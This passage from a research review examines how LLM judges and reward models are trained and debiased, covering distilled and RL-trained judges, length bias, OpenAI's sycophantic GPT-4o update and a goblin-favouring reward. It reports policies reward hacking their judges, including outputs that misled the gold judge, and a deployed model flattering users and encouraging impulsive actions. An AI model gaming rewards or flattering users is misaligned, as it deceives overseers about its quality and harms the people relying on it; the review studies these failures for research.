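- Distilled judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then went through the same GRPO training.

The GRPO reward was 1 − (error)²/81, or −1 if the judge gave no valid score, so a judge that was 3 points off still received 0.89. Unlike the match reward, it is highest when the judge gives the average score of similar answers, so it doesn't push uncertain judgments to extremes. In the distilled judges, GRPO mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10% to less than 1%. Most of the difference between these judges and the RL-only judges therefore came from imitation.

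The researchers used each judge's scores to train policies based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B for up to 1,200 GRPO steps. The gold judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. In the table, agreement with the gold judge is scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct predictor, 14B | 87.8 | fall by the end |
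| Direct predictor with written criteria, 14B | 89.7 | fall by the end |
| RL-only, 4B | 85.1 | fall by the end |
| RL-only, 8B | 86.0 | fall by the end |
| Distilled, 4B | 85.9 | keep rising |
| Distilled, 8B | 89.3 | keep rising |

Policies trained with direct predictors or RL-only judges earned rising scores from their own judge while the gold judge's scores fell. With larger direct predictors, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. With the distilled judges, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, but the policies achieved this with outputs that misled the gold judge, not with better answers.

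Agreement with the gold judge predicted these outcomes poorly. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet the gold judge rated well only the policies trained against the distilled one. The direct predictor that used criteria written by the gold judge for each prompt agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the distilled 8B judge did, but policies trained against it still got worse. Agreement was measured on 738 ordinary examples, but policies soon stop writing ordinary answers during training.

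The amount of reasoning the judge had learned made more difference. Liu and colleagues also distilled 8B judges from shorter reasoning. Policies trained with a judge that used about 43 tokens per judgment suffered more from reward hacking than those trained with one that used about 200, and the original judge, which used about 980, gave the best results on average. But policies trained with a distilled 1.7B judge still got worse, though less severely than those trained with a direct predictor of the same size.

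### What the gold judge's scores reveal about label quirks

The gold judge supplied the labels, so any quirk in the labels was also the gold judge's. If a smaller judge had learned that quirk exactly, a policy that exploited it would have scored well with both, so a falling gold score must have another cause. The smaller judge may have been biased before training, exaggerated a weak preference in the labels, or misjudged unfamiliar answers.

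The RL-only results are therefore not evidence that those judges absorbed the labels' quirks, but they do show that RL on labels alone gave no visible protection against reward hacking compared with direct prediction. This suggests that written reasoning is not enough to keep a judge focused on quality.

The distilled judges are more relevant to label quirks, because the outputs they rewarded also misled the labeler, gpt-oss-120b. This suggests that a judge can copy its labeler's blind spots. But the blind spot may instead be common among language models, and the Qwen3 judges may have had it from the start. A policy trained against one of them also scored highly (89.6%) on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. GPT-4.1 hadn't learned from gpt-oss-120b in this experiment. Showing the same outputs to Qwen3 judges before training would help to distinguish these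 explanations.

The comparison also differs from the one between RL-trained judges and classifiers. The direct predictors kept the language model's output layer and learned from individual scores, so they were not Bradley-Terry classifiers. In a smaller test with pairwise labels, Liu and colleagues used the ordinary match reward and again found that a policy trained against a distilled judge scored well with the gold judge, while one trained against a direct predictor did not. They didn't train an RL-only judge on those labels, so the study has no judge that learned from the match reward alone.

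### Judges of stories

Raychev and colleagues did train such judges on their gold judge's labels. They compared them with direct judges, which learned by supervised training to output only the verdict. To train a policy, they had it write two stories for each prompt. A judge compared the two stories in both orders, and the policy learned from the judge's choice by online DPO, a version of DPO that keeps collecting new pairs as the policy changes.

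The GRPO judges agreed with the gold judge's labels more often than the direct judges did at every size, but the policies trained with them were usually worse. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak score under the gold judge. Across all eight, the direct judges' policies peaked an average of 126 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The policies trained with GRPO judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges.

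Further training could make a GRPO judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One judge agreed with 79.2% of the labels after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. In another comparison, a policy trained with the finished GRPO judge peaked at 803 points and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the same judge model before any judge training scored 542 at that step.

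The gold judge may have favored policies trained with direct judges, which would weaken this apparent evidence against RL-trained judges. Like the direct judges, it gave verdicts without reasoning, and it came from the same Qwen3 family as all the judges. If it shared a bias with the direct judges, policies that exploited that bias would look better than they were. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a direct judge's policy at its peak had the same opening line, yet the gold judge rated them highly. When another model, Qwen3-235B, compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the direct judge's policy 42 times, which is too close to half to show a preference.

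As in the Meta and Yale study, falling scores from the gold judge don't show that a judge learned the labels' quirks. But fitting the labels better didn't make the GRPO judges safer to optimize against.

### Length in trained policies

Jia and colleagues avoided the need for a gold judge by measuring two symptoms in creative writing: excessive length and unnecessary passages that explain or praise the text. They trained one policy against a classifier and another against their GRPO-trained generative judge.

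| Policy | Mean length of response | Mean length of unnecessary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 1,251 | 125 |
| RL against the classifier | 1,872 | 417 |
| RL against the generative judge | 1,292 | 58 |

The policy trained against the classifier wrote responses 50% longer than the supervised model's, while the policy trained against the generative judge wrote responses only 3% longer. This is the clearest sign from policy training that a classifier can have a stronger length bias than an RL-trained judge, but the two policies also learned by different RL algorithms, which may account for some of the difference. RL-trained judges don't reliably prevent exploitation, since a policy that Lai and colleagues trained against one collapsed.

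*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports a serious length bias in its generative judges, which preferred longer outputs regardless of the quality of their reasoning. The developers tried training the judges on answers of more varied length, adding adversarial examples and changing the architecture. These measures often seemed sufficient before RL but failed once a policy trained against the judge. The developers therefore monitored the policy's output length during RL and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without getting better. A bias test on fixed answers would not have revealed the problem, just as agreement did not in the Meta and Yale study.

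Two papers from 2026 describe similar problems. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, ordinary GRPO on a preference reward doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled the reward by length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so the model didn't need the extra length to do well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* adds penalties during training as new forms of reward hacking appear. For creative writing, at least three penalties target excessive length, including one for stories that keep adding epilogues after reaching a natural end.

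Developers can also limit the damage without correcting the judge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trained its policy against a pairwise judge and kept the version from step 20 to limit drift, although another version scored higher with the judge. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

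In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favor agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

The analysis by Shapira and colleagues shows how a modest change of this kind could reverse a model's behavior. Suppose agreeable answers score 0.5 points lower than others on the main reward and 1 point higher on user feedback. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and user feedback 20%, agreeable answers score 0.2 points lower overall, and training makes them rarer. If the weights are 60% and 40%, they score 0.1 points higher, and training makes them more common. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI hasn't published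 its own.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. That response was a poor safeguard because it reflected the same kind of approval that the new reward measured.

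OpenAI doesn't say what kind of judge turned the ratings into rewards. A thumbs-up also rates a single answer, so these were not preference labels in the sense used here. The episode is good evidence that a policy can amplify a quirk in human feedback, but it can't show whether a classifier or an RL-trained judge would have amplified it more.

### A reward for goblins

Training a policy against a reward can expose a bias that nobody would have thought to test for. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to encourage playful language. OpenAI's researchers compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward tended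 to score answers with those words higher.

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. The habit also spread to other responses, even though the reward applied only to this personality. During training, mentions increased by almost the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI had also reused some of the models' outputs as examples for supervised training, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too.

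In this case too, OpenAI doesn't say what kind of judge it used or whether that judge was trained on preference labels. A judge that was only prompted to reward playful answers might have shown the same preference for goblins. We can see the bias in the policy's behavior, but we can't tell where it came from without the judge's training data.

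## What debiasing experiments show about where the bias comes from

OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward, but did not explain why the reward favored goblins. To trace a judge's bias further back, researchers can change a possible source and measure the bias again. If changing the labels removes the bias, it probably came from the labels. If the bias remains, the base model or the training objective becomes a more likely source.

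Retraining on new pairs that contradict a bias, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, can suppress even a bias that the base model already had, so a drop in the bias doesn't show that it came from the labels. Deleting the pairs that tilt the labels toward lists avoids this problem, as long as the remaining pairs are neutral.

### Deleting and reweighting pairs

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) includes such a deletion. A standard Bradley-Terry classifier trained on data with format-biased pairs chose answers with bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Retraining without those pairs removed only part of the bias and substantially lowered accuracy on RewardBench. The deleted pairs therefore accounted for some of the bias, but the classifier had also learned something about quality from them. The rest of the bias may have come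 from the base model or from subtler patterns in the remaining pairs.

*Patterning in Practice* keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. The researchers trained a classifier from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs and estimated how each pair affected its losses on RM-Bench. They then reweighted the pairs to improve accuracy on hard questions, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, at the expense of accuracy on easy questions, where the correct answer has it. About 5% of pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped their labels. Over five runs, retraining with these weights raised average accuracy on hard pairs from 42.4% to 56.6% and lowered it on easy pairs from 87.6% to 73.6%.

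On chat questions, the gap between easy and hard pairs disappeared after debiasing. Accuracy went from 90.5% on easy pairs and 29.9% on hard ones to about 66% on both. On code questions, the gap stayed at 44 points, perhaps because the base model sustains the bias there or because the training data contains too few useful code pairs. Zhou and colleagues suspect that pretraining makes length and formatting biases hard to remove, but their experiments don't isolate its effect.

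The weights calculated for the 9B model also reduced the bias in the 2B and 27B Gemma models, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers take this as a sign that the weights reflect something about the data. But the Gemma models were built in similar ways and may share inherited biases, which would also explain why the weights worked less well on Llama. Reweighting can also suppress an inherited bias by giving more weight to the pairs that contradict it.

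### Biases that remain in strong classifiers

Comparing judges that share training data or a base model can also help show where bias comes from. *One Bias After Another* tests five classifiers. Three belong to the Skywork V2 family and share a training pipeline, but they don't all have the same base model. A fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has the same Llama base as one of the Skywork models but was trained differently. The fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa.

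To test for length bias, the researchers paired wrong answers to math problems with correct ones. The correct answers averaged 171 words in their short form and 477 in a wordier rewrite. To test for sycophancy, they measured how often a judge accepted a user's wrong answer to a question the judge could otherwise answer correctly. All results are percentages.

| Classifier | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, long correct answer | Long, after correction | Accepts user's wrong answer |
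|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 | 63.3 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 58.3 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 30.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 23.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 43.1 |

The DeBERTa model favored the longer answer, while the four newer ones penalized it. The researchers attribute this reversal to training data that developers curated to remove length bias. The table fits that explanation, since the three Skywork models lost 8 to 14 points on long answers, while the Ai2 model lost 25 despite sharing its base with a Skywork model that lost only 7.5. However, the 8-billion-parameter model that lengthened the answers may have added mistakes. On RewardBench 2, the newer classifiers still tend to score longer answers higher.

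The correction in the fourth column needs no retraining. The researchers average the classifier's final hidden state h over long answers and subtract the average over short ones, which gives a direction p of length 1. They then remove that direction from every answer's state before the classifier scores it:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

The same method corrects the bias against hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the classifiers' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points before the correction and by almost nothing after it. The method also reduced the bias toward certain positions in a list of options for three of the five classifiers. Correcting length, hedging and position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

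The correction worked poorly on sycophancy. On one set of questions, it lowered the rate at which the larger Skywork Qwen model accepted a user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the user was right and the classifier had been wrong, acceptance also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The classifier seems to represent harmful and useful agreement in much the same way.

The study also found a bias toward the style of particular language models. It measured how much more probable each answer was under one model than under nine others, then correlated this with the reward. All five classifiers gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Three of them are not built on Qwen, so a preference for their own base model can't fully explain the bias.

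The published correlations for all ten language models give a rough test of where this bias comes from. The two 8B Skywork classifiers, which share training but not a base model, have very similar correlations (r = 0.92). The two Llama-based classifiers, which were trained on different data, are less alike (r = 0.54). That suggests the bias comes from the training data, but the Ai2 model and the smallest Skywork model share neither data nor a base and still reach 0.87, so ten values can't settle the question. The simple correction can't settle it either, because a bias that lies along one direction in the network could have come from the base model or the training data.

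### Crome's counterfactual examples

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a Google DeepMind method that changes the data without requiring developers to name the biases in advance. Gemini 2.0 Flash identifies the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. If it adds an error to a good answer, the two versions form a new training pair in which the original is preferred.

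Crome also attaches pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labels them as ties. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

loss = −½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ],

which is lowest when the scores are equal. These pairs resemble the mismatched prompts in Liu and colleagues' RRM, and they discourage any preference that doesn't depend on the question.

Crome raised the RewardBench accuracy of a classifier based on Gemma-2-9B from 79.1% to 85.5%, compared with 83.5% for RRM. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 97.3% to 96.3%. On difficult chat, Crome beat the standard classifier but scored 3.3 points below RRM. The largest gain was on safety questions, from 69% to 84%, which suggests that Gemini's rewrites taught the classifier about quality as well as reducing its biases. Every version with tied pairs did better than a version without them. Tied pairs don't indicate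 which answer is better, so their benefit probably came from weakening preferences unrelated to the question. This benefit doesn't show whether those preferences came from the labels or the base model.

### CIRM's edited neurons

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, a method for correcting an already trained classifier while it scores answers. CIRM identifies neurons whose activity rises or falls with any of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. It then holds those neurons at their median activity, so they no longer respond to differences between answers. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter classifier, and less than 0.1% in FsfairX, which has 7 billion parameters.

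CIRM did little harm to accuracy but also did little to reduce bias. RewardBench accuracy rose by 0.2 points for GRM and 0.1 for FsfairX. On hard RM-Bench pairs, accuracy rose by 1.9 points for GRM and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX. The benefit was larger when GRM labeled training data for Llama-3-8B, whose length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, although its answers didn't get shorter.

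Most of the neurons linked to these features were in the classifiers' early layers. The network may detect length or bold type there, but detecting a feature is different from preferring it. To find out whether the classifiers inherited the preference from their base models, the researchers would also have had to study those models.

### The information in a longer answer

Length and formatting can carry real information, so a judge could lose a useful clue if these remedies make it ignore them. The table shows how several remedies affected RM-Bench accuracy, in percent.

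| Remedy and classifier | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted data, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 66.9 → 66.4 |
| Fixed length penalty, FsfairX | 88.4 → 82.4 | 49.8 → 59.6 | 71.3 → 73.0 |
| Length calibration, FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 49.8 → 80.1 | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| CIRM, FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 71.3 → 71.2 |

The length calibration estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts that trend. It overcorrected on RM-Bench, where FsfairX went from favoring elaborate answers to favoring plain ones by about 20 points, but the overall score didn't change. On RewardBench, whose answers don't come in matched styles, the same calibration raised accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%. The right amount of correction therefore depends on the answers being judged.

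The objection is clearly right about some safety questions. When a harmless question sounds dangerous, the worse answer is often a short refusal, so length helps identify the useful one. After *Patterning in Practice* reweighted the data, accuracy on the easy pairs of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, and accuracy on pairs with matched styles fell from 92.2% to 75.4%. The paper traced much of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this in a further experiment. Setting separate targets for each subject raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the original targets.

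Another approach adds a signal about relevance and leaves length alone. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a program can reconstruct the prompt from an answer and uses this to train a classifier. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. But this signal also has trouble with refusals, which can look off-topic even when they are appropriate, so the researchers switch it off in some cases.

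The objection is a reason to test remedies on cases where the longer answer is better as well as cases where it is worse, but it doesn't justify a preference for padding.

### When one bias replaces another

Even a successful length correction can make a policy worse in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one feature from a reward can push a policy toward another feature that the judge also overvalues.

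A simple case shows how. Suppose a judge's score rises by 1 point for each standard deviation of length and by 0.5 for each standard deviation of confidence. Longer answers tend to hedge more, so the two features have a correlation of −0.5. If both are normally distributed and the KL coefficient is 1, training changes average confidence by

0.5 + (−0.5 × 1) = 0.

The reward for length cancels the reward for confidence. If a developer removes length from the score, training raises confidence by half a standard deviation, even though the judge rewards confidence no more than before.

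The researchers looked for this effect by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the Skywork Llama classifier. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each version four times. As the penalty increased from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so RL alone didn't cause the change.

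The classifier already had a bias that could explain the rise in confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, its accuracy fell by 27.1 points when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. But the rise was small, and the policy may have become less accurate simply because it wrote less and so had less room to work out an answer.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that judge scores on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known, because a correction's effect depends partly on which answers the policy tends to write. The length calibration discussed above shows the problem in practice. Across five classifiers, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 in pooled answers to different prompts, but didn't reduce it among answers to the same prompt. One classifier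 also became 3.6 points less accurate at selecting the best of 64 solutions to math problems.

The researchers surveyed 30 published debiasing studies, and none reported enough to rule out such a substitution. They recommend using the corrected judge to train a policy or select answers, then measuring correctness along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Jia and colleagues' comparison is limited in the same way, because the policy trained with their generative judge may have exploited a bias they didn't measure.

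### The same remedy for both kinds of judge

Bias-aware training by Zhou and colleagues appears to be the only remedy tested on both a classifier and an RL-trained judge using the same preference labels. It greatly reduced bias in both, so training data can change the biases of either kind of judge. But the pairs added to the training data directly contradicted the biases, so they could have removed inherited biases too.

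Srivastava and colleagues come close to providing a second case. They applied Crome to classifiers and to judges that compare two answers, and with Gemma-2-9B the gains on RewardBench were nearly equal, at 6.3 and 6.6 points. However, they trained both kinds with supervised learning.

Some remedies for bias in RL-trained judges change the reward but keep the preference labels. A consistency reward reduced position bias in J1, which suggests that the ordinary match reward had helped the bias persist. Results from rewards for giving sound reasons are harder to interpret, because these rewards also give the judge extra information.

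No published experiment seems to have removed the format-biased pairs from a training set and retrained both a classifier and an RL-trained judge from the same base model. Comparing how much each judge's bias fell would show which one had learned more of its bias from those labels.
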